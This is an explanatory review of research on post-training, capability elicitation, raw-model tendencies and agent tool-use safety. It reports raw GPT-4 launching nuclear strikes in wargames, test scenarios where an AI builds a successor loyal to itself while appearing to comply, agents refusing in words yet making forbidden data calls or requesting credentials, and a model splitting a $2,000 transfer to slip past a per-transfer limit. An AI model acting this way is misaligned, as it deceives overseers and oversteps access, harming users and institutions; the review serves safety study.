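Another way to look for abilities that a model shows only unreliably is to let it try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems on which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 2% chance per try and 256 tries, this is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%. Someone who can recognise a correct answer can therefore almost always get one from a model that usually fails on a single try.

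The formula applies to one problem at a time. If a model averages 2% over a benchmark because it has a 2% chance of solving each problem, its pass@256 is about 99%. If it always solves the same 2% of problems and never the others, its pass@256 is 2%. To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers draw *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones and calculate 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers.

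Lucky guesses can inflate the result. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would find the right answer within 256 tries about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind some correct answers. In a set of school mathematics problems, there were 25 that the raw model had each solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of these, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning.

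### What reinforcement learning adds

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to ask whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes its existing ones reliable. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small raw model, on mathematics problems and tested it on 821 other problems of the same kind.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Solved on one try (pass@1) | Solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) |
|---|---|---|
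| Raw model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's single-try score but reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. In a separate comparison on the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a raw model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model find its existing solutions more often. Training on a stronger model's answers did extend the range of problems a model could solve. Their mathematics experiments started from raw models, but those on code and images started from models that already had some tuning. In this literature, "base model" often means only the model before the training under study.

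If reinforcement learning mostly makes likely answers likelier, a different way of sampling should have much of the same effect without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) samples whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability. Suppose a raw model gives one answer beginning with A a 40% chance, and two answers beginning with B 30% each. Ordinary sampling starts with B 60% of the time. With the new weights, 0.4⁴ for the first answer and 0.3⁴ for each of the others, A comes up about 61% of the time. Low-temperature sampling, a common method that sharpens the choice of each token separately, would instead favour B even more strongly than ordinary sampling does. The new method favours openings that lead to one very likely answer over openings that lead to many less likely ones.

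Nobody can calculate these weights for every possible answer, so the program approximates them. It writes a block of text, picks a random point, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version according to how probable the model rates each one. After ten such rounds, it adds another block. Resampling in this way raised the score of a raw model specialised in mathematics from 49.6% to 74.8% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The same model reached 78.5% with reinforcement learning. On programming problems, which the reinforcement learning had not covered, resampling scored 57.3% and reinforcement learning 53.7%. Resampling used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

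Low-temperature sampling alone had reached 69.0% on MATH500, so the new method added about six points. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that the new method gave no consistent gain on harder problems. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning raised a small raw model's single-try accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the raw model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the raw model to begin with the word "Alright" was enough to recover 35%. With 256 tries, the raw model with substituted tokens solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The training had changed few token choices, but each one affected all the text that followed, and sharpening the raw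 model's own preferences did not produce the same choices.

Most of the newest work on single-answer problems supports a modest version of Yue and colleagues' conclusion, as Verma's runs did. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with their starting versions, all of which already had reasoning training. When the token limit was tight, most of the change came from whether a model finished its answer. When it was generous, the released models were right more often on problems that both versions finished. Problems that the starting version had got wrong on all eight tries added at most 2.1 points on any test set. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a small model given 256 tries could solve 5.4% of the problems only after reinforcement learning and 6.3% only before it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports on 29 easy problems that a model got right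 only after training. When given up to 64 tries, the untrained model solved all 29, although longer training did modestly improve reasoning.

There are exceptions, but in most of them training extended something the model could already partly do. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports real gains at 128 tries, but only where pretraining had left room for improvement and the tasks were just beyond what the model could reliably do. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes models that made almost no progress for a long time and then suddenly learned to solve nearly everything in training, which it interprets as the discovery of new procedures. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to chain longer series of sub-problems if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, but otherwise taught it nothing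 about chaining. That result conflicts with an earlier paper in which a model learned to combine skills it had only practised separately.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a formula to show why a model learns nothing from problems it always fails. A common training method samples a group of answers to each problem and gives answer *i* the credit (rᵢ − r̄)/(σ + ε), where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ the group's average, σ the spread of rewards and ε a tiny constant. If every answer is wrong, every rᵢ equals r̄ and every credit is zero. The researchers picked 20 problems near the edge of a model's ability, fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to them and then applied reinforcement learning, repeating this for three rounds. Averaged over five models, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in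 256 tries) rose by 9.8 points, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. According to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a gain that persists over many tries doesn't prove that the model has a new strategy, though it is the clearest practical sign of one.

### Why long tasks are different

The distinction between reliability and ability weakens as tasks get longer. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is below 1%. If training raises its accuracy per step to 99%, it succeeds on 37% of single attempts. In practice, the second model can do something the first can't, although training only made each step more reliable.

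Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, looked for this effect in a small model with a search tool. Some of their questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 tries and up to five rounds of search, the model solved 77 of 100 such questions before reinforcement learning and 81 after it. Fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same training problems lowered the count to 73. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain from reinforcement learning to chained searches, but the evidence for that is thin. The model solved five questions it had previously missed and missed one it had previously solved, and the changes were the same for questions whose two searches were independent. The model had also been instruction-tuned before the experiment.

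*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares agents trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. Given enough turns, the trained agents solved more tasks, however many tries both had. With few turns, their advantage shrank and sometimes reversed. The researchers then put both versions of one small model in identical situations. The trained version chose the better next action in only 46.8% of cases on a coding task and 42.8% in a simple navigation game. After the researchers inserted a mistake, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%, and the trained version went on to complete the coding task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the original model.

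In these tests, training mainly improved recovery from errors and performance in the later stages of long tasks. That fits raw models' weakness at persistence, though Zhu and colleagues do not establish that their starting models were raw. An agent that recovers better but is slightly worse at each step may be the wrong choice for tasks where a mistake can't be undone, such as making payments.

### What a low score means at a gate

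A reviewer deciding whether to give a model more access doesn't need to settle whether further training creates an ability or makes it dependable, because either way the resulting agent can do things that the raw model failed to do in the test. The extra work can also be modest. Supplying an opening word recovered a third of the gain from training in one case, three examples turned a raw model into a passable assistant, and 20 worked solutions a round extended what five models could solve. AI agents may also be able to do this work without people. PostTrainBench, a public benchmark whose results the research group Epoch AI republishes, measures how well agents can post-train small raw models with fixed computing power and no human help.

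A raw model's low score is therefore not evidence of safety, because someone who obtains the weights may bring out abilities that the tester's methods did not. The score also gives no evidence about what the model would choose to do with those abilities. METR advised training a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before evaluating it. METR's further work raised the tuned GPT-4's score by only eight points, which suggests that testing a well-tuned model comes closer to measuring the most it can do, but METR still expected substantial room for improvement.

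Good elicitation also requires letting the model use enough tokens. Yang selected problems on which reinforcement learning had helped under a limit of about 4,000 tokens. The starting model's score on these problems rose from 44% to 80% when the limit was raised to about 64,000, above the trained model's 68%. A tester who used only the lower limit would have wrongly concluded that the starting model couldn't solve many problems for which it just needed more tokens.

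An attacker can try repeatedly, so pass@256 is a better measure than pass@1 of the risk from abilities such as writing software exploits. It may be worth testing both the raw and tuned models for these abilities, because tuning can remove rare solutions that an attacker with the raw weights would still find after many attempts.

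## Experiments on how raw pretrained models choose to act

Researchers can count which actions a raw model chooses, even if it is a poor agent. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) did this in a simulated crisis with models that included a raw version of GPT-4. More recent experiments use small models trained from scratch, because researchers who control the training text can trace a model's tendencies back to it.

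### A wargame with eight nations

The game had eight fictional nations, named after colours, each with a history, goals and rivals. One language model played all eight. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation wrote private reasoning and then chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks and trade agreements to invasion and nuclear attack. Each nation could take up to three actions a day and send any number of messages. GPT-3.5 then summarised the consequences for the next day. The prompt told the players that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

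Rivera and colleagues ran ten games with each of five models from each of three starting points: no incident, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models are now long out of date. Four of them (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat) were tuned. The last column below shows what a player would do if it chose at random, with equal odds, among the 27 kinds of action.

| Share of all actions | Raw GPT-4 | Tuned GPT-4 | Other tuned models | Even draw |
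|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strikes | 6.7–7.1% | 0% | 0–0.2% | 7.4% |
| Other violence, such as invasion | 5.4–6.4% | 0–0.1% | 0–4.8% | 14.8% |
| Non-violent escalation, such as sanctions | 11.6–12.3% | 3.7–6.3% | 1.2–13.2% | 22.2% |

The raw model launched about one nuclear strike for every three messages it sent, while the tuned GPT-4 launched none in 30 games. But the raw model's rate is close to what choosing actions uniformly at random would give, and the model used other kinds of violence less than half as often as random choice would. Rivera and colleagues also found that it spread its choices much more evenly than the other models did. These results look more like weak preferences than a preference for war, though the comparison with chance is rough because only nations with nuclear capabilities could launch a strike.

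The reasons the raw model gave also suggest that it was continuing a document about a war without keeping to the role of a national leader. Before one full nuclear attack, it wrote, "I just want to have peace in the world." On other turns, its private reasoning was the opening text of *Star Wars*, "blahblah blahblah blah", or a copy of the instruction to write some reasoning. Rivera and colleagues warn that such statements probably don't explain the choices that followed.

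Rivera and colleagues reported the raw model separately because it had no training to follow instructions or avoid harm, and because companies don't deploy models like it. It could also read less text at once, so the researchers removed the log of past actions from its prompt and left only the summaries of their consequences. Removing the log made no significant difference to three of the tuned models, but the researchers did not run that check on the raw model. The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 also can't show which part of post-training stopped the nuclear strikes, because the tuned version had been trained both to follow instructions and to avoid harm.

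One tuned model, GPT-3.5, escalated about as much as the raw model in the experiment by Rivera and colleagues. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, then added up each nation's scores for the day. GPT-3.5 took far fewer extreme actions than the raw model but roughly twice as many actions overall, so its total was similar.

### Later wargames

The follow-up studies help to interpret the result for raw GPT-4, but they used tuned models, so that result still rests on 30 games with one model. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the game with a small instruction-tuned model from the French company Mistral. They lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.01, which made the model's choices less random. This alone cut the average escalation score by 48%. A prompt that asked the model to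 think about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57%.

The scoring explains some of the effect of temperature. The worst action adds 60 points and the most peaceful ones subtract only 2, so a player that chose uniformly at random from the list would average about 12 points per action and look aggressive. Rivera and colleagues ran the raw model only at a temperature of 1, so they can't say how much of its escalation came from sampling.

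Tuned models are still inconsistent. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight recent models to recommend a course of action in 76 kinds of crisis. Depending on the model, 8–23% of the answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, and a model gave the same answer on all five tries for only 43% of prompts. In the simulated crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was restrained and won no games without deadlines, but it escalated and won 75% of the games that had them. The paper suggests that safety training may produce restraint that depends on context, though outsiders can't establish that the training caused it. Tuning thus reduces the inconsistency seen in raw models but does not remove it.

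### Alignment priors

The wargame shows what one raw model did, but not where its tendencies came from. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on how AI is portrayed in its training text. They use the term "alignment prior" for the probability distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a raw model draws on when a prompt gives it a particular role, written P(action | role, situation). One model can have many such priors, because it may predict different behaviour from an AI assistant than from a loan shark.

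Tice and colleagues trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the first on 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. For the second, they filtered out documents that discussed AI, about 9% of the web text. For the third and fourth, they added artificial news articles, research papers, science fiction and other documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. The AIs in the third model's artificial documents misbehaved, while those in the fourth's considered misbehaving and decided against it.

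The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of situations, each with two possible actions. In one, the AI has to design its own successor, and can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it loyal to the AI's own values while appearing to comply. The artificial documents included about 2,800 of each kind matching each question in the first set below, and none matching the questions in the second set.

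| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, unmatched questions | Matched questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

For the last column, all four models went through the same post-training, which used more than two million examples of instruction-following and other tasks, followed by a round of preference training. They were also prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs still did much better than the ordinary one, so pretraining continued to influence behavior after post-training.

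The model that had read about misbehaving AIs did better after post-training than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. The timing of that exposure matters, because when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the raw models made misaligned choices 67–74% of the time and still did so about 42% of the time after post-training. An alignment test on raw models can therefore be a poor guide to which of them will behave best after post-training.

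### What a two-option question can measure

Random choices would score 50% on these questions, so the ordinary raw model's 45% is hard to interpret. The model might consistently choose the misaligned action in nearly half of the situations, or it might have almost no preference in any of them. Small models also tend to favour whichever option comes first. A model that always picked the first option on 80% of questions, and the aligned action on the rest, would score 40% after averaging over both orders. Tice and colleagues averaged over both orders and four phrasings of the question. For most prompts, the models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time, but the ordinary model had the strongest order bias of the four models.

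The low scores are easier to trust, since neither random guessing nor a bias towards one position can produce 9%. But the models may have learned little beyond what an AI should do in the dilemmas that safety researchers write about. The unmatched questions came from different source texts, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets, in the same format and on similar themes. When Tice and colleagues instead used general stories about kind and reliable AIs, the results were much worse.

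The ordinary model's score of 34% after post-training may make the usual approach look worse than it is. With the same prompt, three public chat models of about the same size scored between 8% and 19%, and one of them did slightly better than the model trained on documents about aligned AIs. The public models differ in their training data and post-training, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it shows that a low score doesn't require special pretraining documents. Tice and colleagues also had the money for only one training run per condition, and their models were too weak to test as agents with tools, so the experiments measured only which action a model would select in a written scenario.

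### Values added early or late

Tice and colleagues found that adding documents near the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit, which would let a developer adjust an existing raw model with little extra training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about values. They think a raw model learns to imitate many characters from its training text and that post-training builds the assistant out of these, so they tried to put a suitable character into the text from the beginning. They had another model write short first-person comments based on a written set of values, and inserted these into about 10% of the pretraining documents.

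The largest models had 3 billion parameters. After identical post-training, those that had seen the comments throughout pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest in a set of moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted. They also chose risky actions less often than the other models. Models that saw the comments only at the end, or never, ranked learning and creativity highest and chose risky actions at similar rates. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points for a smaller model trained on less text to 19 points for the larger one. Adding the comments late was enough for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

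The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Tice and colleagues' late documents covered the kinds of dilemma that appeared in the test, and a model can learn such specific lessons quickly. Minder and colleagues tested whether a general set of values carried over to unfamiliar dilemmas, which may take longer to learn. Minder and colleagues also kept the amount of added text equal, whereas Tice and colleagues' early version had about ten times as many documents as the late one.

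*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a similar effect in raw models that had no further training after pretraining. An ordinary raw model gave harmful output for 9.9% of attack prompts, compared with 2.9% and 1.0% for two models whose pretraining data included safety reflections. Both experiments used models much smaller than current frontier models, but they suggest that developers can begin alignment before training a model to be an assistant.

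### Raw models that refuse

Some raw models refuse harmful requests, although *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) states the usual view that they do not. When 100 harmful requests came in a format that labelled the speakers as user and assistant, the raw versions of Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 1 refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. These figures are approximate because the count relied on opening phrases such as "I cannot". A raw model can produce these phrases because a refusal is a likely next line in a conversation where somebody asks an assistant for something terrible.

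One objection is that these models were not really raw. Qwen's developers report that the pretraining data for the next version, Qwen2, included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. Google filtered the pretraining data for Gemma 2 to make harmful output less likely. Any web text collected after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 may also contain its refusals. Some researchers add refusals on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) used a model to rewrite harmful web pages as conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why.

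LLaMA 1 is the hardest case for this objection, because Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT's release and the model still refused about half of the requests. But its refusals were short and blunt, and it often claimed that it did not understand or could not help. Pythia, an older raw model trained on a public collection of text, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the speakers' labels. When two opening sentences introduced a conversation with a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, again often with excuses of this kind. So chat-style training data probably explains the fluent refusals of newer models, but a raw model can produce cruder ones without it.

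Researchers have also studied models' activations, the numbers a model computes while reading. Subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction in the model's internal space. In many chat models, removing this direction stops refusals and adding it causes them. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that harmful requests also shift a raw model's activations along the refusal direction of its chat version, and concludes that safety training reuses something already in the raw model.

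*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It compares the raw model's own direction with the one that controls refusal after tuning, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Across 13 checkpoints from late in pretraining, the similarity stayed at about 0.14 to 0.16, which was above chance but did not grow as pretraining continued. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) likewise found little refusal in a raw model from the OLMo family, while every later checkpoint refused nearly all the selected prompts.

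Both accounts could be partly right. Distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones helps predict text, so a raw model may learn to do it during pretraining. Post-training may then build most of the link between recognising harm and refusing. The contribution of each stage probably also varies between models, depending on how much assistant-style text their pretraining data contained.

This makes "raw" a matter of degree. All these models fit the usual definition because they were trained only to predict text, but some of that text came from assistants or was written for them. Even Tice and colleagues trained their raw models on a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions so that the models would recognise the test format. Anyone testing a "base model" needs to know what it was trained on. Otherwise, they may attribute behaviour to pretraining in general when it came from a few deliberately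 chosen documents.

### Neutral, hostile or unsettled

Ordinary web text had already given the raw model an unflattering idea of how AIs behave, since removing discussion of AI from that text lowered the score on two-option questions from 45% to 31%. Taken alone, the 45% score and the near-even spread of actions in the wargame seem to support the view that a raw model has abilities but no particular tendencies. People who treat post-training as the only stage that matters for alignment tend to assume this.

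That result is also the best evidence that raw models are hostile, better than the nuclear strikes, but it falls well short of showing a settled preference for harm. Tice and colleagues' ordinary raw model chose the aligned action more often than not. Misaligned choices were a clear majority only after they added documents about misbehaving AIs late in training.

On this evidence, "unsettled" best describes how raw models behave. The role and situation in the prompt determine much of what a raw model does, and its training text determines how it plays each role. Adding two sentences made Pythia refuse all harmful requests, up from about one in eight, and raw GPT-4 could write about world peace and launch a nuclear attack in the same turn. The behavior isn't random, though, since the right documents reliably pushed misaligned choices below 10%.

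A model without stable goals can be as dangerous as a hostile one if it has real tools. Each nation in the raw GPT-4 games took about 36 actions. If each action independently had a 7% chance of being a nuclear strike, a nation would launch at least one in about 93% of games, even if the model had no lasting goal of doing so.

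## Experiments that give the same model tools

Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse in words, and most safety tests check only what the model writes. That is nearly enough for a chatbot, but an agent can write a refusal and still make a harmful tool call in the same run. In 2026, several research groups tested how often models carry out requests with tools that they refuse in conversation. Every model they tested did this at least some of the time, but the rate varied greatly with the model, the prompt and the way the researchers counted.

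### Refusing in words and making the call anyway

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models that were at or near the frontier in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. In each of six fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law, the models had four or five simulated tools that returned invented personal data. Seven scenarios per field were designed to make the model fetch data it should have left alone, and five of these used known tricks for getting past refusals. Two more scenarios contained legitimate requests.

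The researchers ran every scenario under three system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. One was neutral, one told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and one encouraged it to call tools freely. With repetitions and other variations, this gave 17,420 usable runs. The researchers used fixed rules to determine whether a run contained a forbidden call. They counted the model's final message as a refusal if it declined the request and contained none of the planted data.

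Under the safety-minded prompt, 219 of the roughly 4,500 attempts at misuse (about 5%) produced both a refusal and a forbidden call, and all six models did this. The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is more useful for judging whether a refusal means that nothing happened. Under the same prompt, that share ranged from 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. Under the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused (79%). In some runs, GPT-5.2 blacked out personal details in its text but included them in full in the arguments of a tool call.

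Some of these calls may have been exploratory, since a model could look something up, see what it is and then decline to pass it on in its final message. Of the 219 runs, 167 contained exactly one forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira think this is hard to explain as exploration, but one lookup followed by a refusal is what exploration would produce. Their better argument is that the query is itself the violation, since in a real hospital or bank it would reach the records as soon as it ran. Even so, these 219 runs were not the worst ones, because by definition none of them revealed the planted data in the final message. Under the same safety-minded prompt, Claude revealed the data in 1% of its misuse runs, and the other models did so in 19–33% of theirs.

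Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, have cleaner evidence on timing. They gave seven small open models (models whose weights anyone can download) a harmful request, a web address and a tool for fetching the page. In 33.6% of the cases where a model fetched the page, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn, so the refusal was not a reaction to the page's contents. The tool could only read, though, and fetching a page and then declining to help may do no harm.

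Comparisons between the models are harder to interpret. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of misuse runs and the other five models in 21–33%. But Claude used no tools in 74% of these runs, and the test can't distinguish recognising a forbidden call from being reluctant to call any tool. When Cartagena and Teixeira looked only at runs with at least one tool call, every model avoided forbidden calls in just 11–24% of them. These rates are low partly because any call to a data tool counted as forbidden in four of the six fields.

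The system prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of misuse runs under the neutral prompt, 73% under the safety-minded prompt and 16% under the prompt that encouraged tool use. A developer who tests an agent with one system prompt and releases it with another therefore learns fairly little about the released version.

In a third of the runs, a checker outside the model blocked forbidden calls. Under the neutral prompt, this lowered the share of runs that exposed personal data by between 6 and 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models still attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without the checker, although the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 10 points. In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the request was an attempt at manipulation and that it would follow proper security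 practice. It then argued that the tools had their own access controls and requested four production credentials. The checker blocked these calls, which would otherwise have exposed the credentials.

### The same request in chat and with tools

Cartagena and Teixeira scored words and actions in the same run. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, instead gave a model a harmful request in ordinary chat, then gave the same model a matching request with tools available. They wrote 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law, two-thirds with tools, and tested five open models. Twenty fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as those that request protected health data or leave out a required approval.

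The main measure is how many of the requests a model refused in chat led to an unsafe call once it had tools. Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, or 52%.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | Same, under a safety-minded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
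| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over to tool use more than twice as often as Llama's. Command R scored well in large part because it called tools less often. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

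The two versions of each request differed in wording as well as in whether the model had tools. The chat prompts never mentioned tools, while the tool prompts told the model which ones to use, so the model received a question in one case and something closer to an order in the other. Some of the gap may also be ordinary inconsistency, since a model that refuses a request in chat will sometimes accept it when it is phrased differently. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the failures to the tools alone.

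In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of tools. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public test set, dropped any that hinted at a particular tool, and kept the wording of the rest unchanged. They then tested eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, changing the instructions around each request in steps.

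A system prompt that encouraged tool use, with no tools provided, made no consistent difference to refusal rates. Showing the models the tools while telling them to answer in ordinary prose lowered refusal rates by 6 to 39 percentage points. When the researchers told the models to call the tools instead, refusal rates were 16 to 84 points lower than in ordinary chat. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of requests in chat, 55% when shown the tools and 10% when told to call them. Gemma 4 12B refused 94%, 87% and 78% in the same three conditions. In most of these models, the presence of tools alone accounted for less than half of the total drop.

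These figures also rest on different measures of compliance. In chat, another language model judged whether the answer was a refusal, while with tools, a program looked for a call to one of the functions that the harmful task required. A model could therefore comply by one standard and not by the other. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, so the results may not carry over to agents that reason at length before acting.

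How safely an agent handles a harmful request also depends on when the request arrives. Most tests present it at the start of a session. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) instead let agents complete up to 20 ordinary tasks before presenting one of 400 harmful requests. All seven models tested became safer. Llama 3.1 8B handled 6% of the requests safely at the start of a session, 39% after one ordinary task and 58% after twenty. The safest model, from the Gemma 4 family, rose from 83% to 92%. Performance on legitimate tool tasks barely changed, so the models had not just stopped using their tools. A test that opens with the harmful request may therefore overstate how unsafe an agent is later in a session. It is still a fair test of what an attacker can get, because an attacker can always start a new session.

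### A bank with a $1,000 limit

These experiments all used obviously harmful requests, whereas *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) used routine requests that happened to break a rule. Its simulated bank limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger transfer to get under the limit. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B each handled five kinds of request in three settings: without tools, with tools but no enforcement, and with tools and a bank that blocked forbidden transfers. Each combination had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,500 runs.

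In the paper's example, a user asks for a transfer of $2,000 to another account, mentions the $1,000 limit and calls the transfer an internal correction. Without tools, the model declines because the amount is over the limit. With tools and no enforcement, it sends $1,000 twice. Each transfer is within the limit, so a filter that checks one transfer at a time would let both through. The ban on splitting applies to the total, which is twice the limit. To catch this, a checker would have to track earlier transfers and link those that belong to the same request. In the setting with enforcement, the model tries to send the whole $2,000 and the bank blocks it.

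| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B, violations with tools | Mistral 7B, violations with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transfer | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Transfer that requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claim of administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Claimed emergency | 12% | 18% |

The results section reports that, without tools, Llama complied perfectly but Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in 2% of the authority cases and 18% of both the arithmetic and the emergency cases, although the abstract states that both models complied perfectly. Mistral's rate in emergencies was the same with tools. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the text violations to misreading the rule, and a model that misreads a rule in conversation will probably misread it with tools too. Another explanation is needed for Mistral's rise from 18% without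 tools to 57% with them on the arithmetic requests, and for all of Llama's violations.

Other details also call for caution. The researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model's output nearly deterministic, and gave it the same prompt in both settings with tools. Its first action should have been the same in both, since the bank had not yet blocked anything, but in the printed example it transferred $1,000 in one and $2,000 in the other. The paper also emphasizes a gap between attempted and completed violations. On the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs with enforcement but completed one in only 41% of runs without it. With no enforcement, nothing should have stopped an attempt from succeeding. The gap is probably an arithmetic error, because 82% of 50 runs is 41 runs, and 41 out of all 100 runs with tools is 41%.

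The comparison with chat is also inexact, because a model without tools can't transfer money whatever the limit is. It gives up nothing by declining, while a model with tools has to abandon a task it could finish. This difference may account for much of the effect of adding tools. In the experiment, two older open models often broke a clear rule to complete a routine task, but the results don't establish how often an agent at a real bank would.

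### What changes inside the model

Researchers can look for the cause of the gap in a model's activations. Gupta and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from each model's chat activations, as in the earlier work on refusal, and measured how strong this signal was just before the model began to respond. The signal was weaker with tools present in four of the five models, all except Llama. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. When a random prompt that led to an unsafe call was compared with a random prompt that did not, the signal was weaker on the first 76–86% of the time.

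To test whether the weak signal caused the unsafe calls, they replaced it with its value from the matching chat request and changed nothing else in the model. If the weak signal were the whole cause, the unsafe calls should have disappeared. Only 13% disappeared in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command R. In Gemma 90% disappeared, but Gemma had made only about 40 unsafe calls. The restored signal usually made the model skip the call rather than make a safer one. When a model still made a call, it was unsafe 80–96% of the time.

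Strengthening the signal further prevented more unsafe calls but also prevented useful ones. In Qwen, the strongest setting that still produced coherent text cut unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, and tool use from 66% to 48% of harmless requests. In Mistral and Llama, removing nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87–90% of harmless ones. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts at all more than which action it chooses.

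It also may not be a refusal signal in every model. Removing a refusal signal should make a model refuse less often in chat. Removing it had that effect in Command R, Mistral and Llama, but Qwen and Gemma refused more often.

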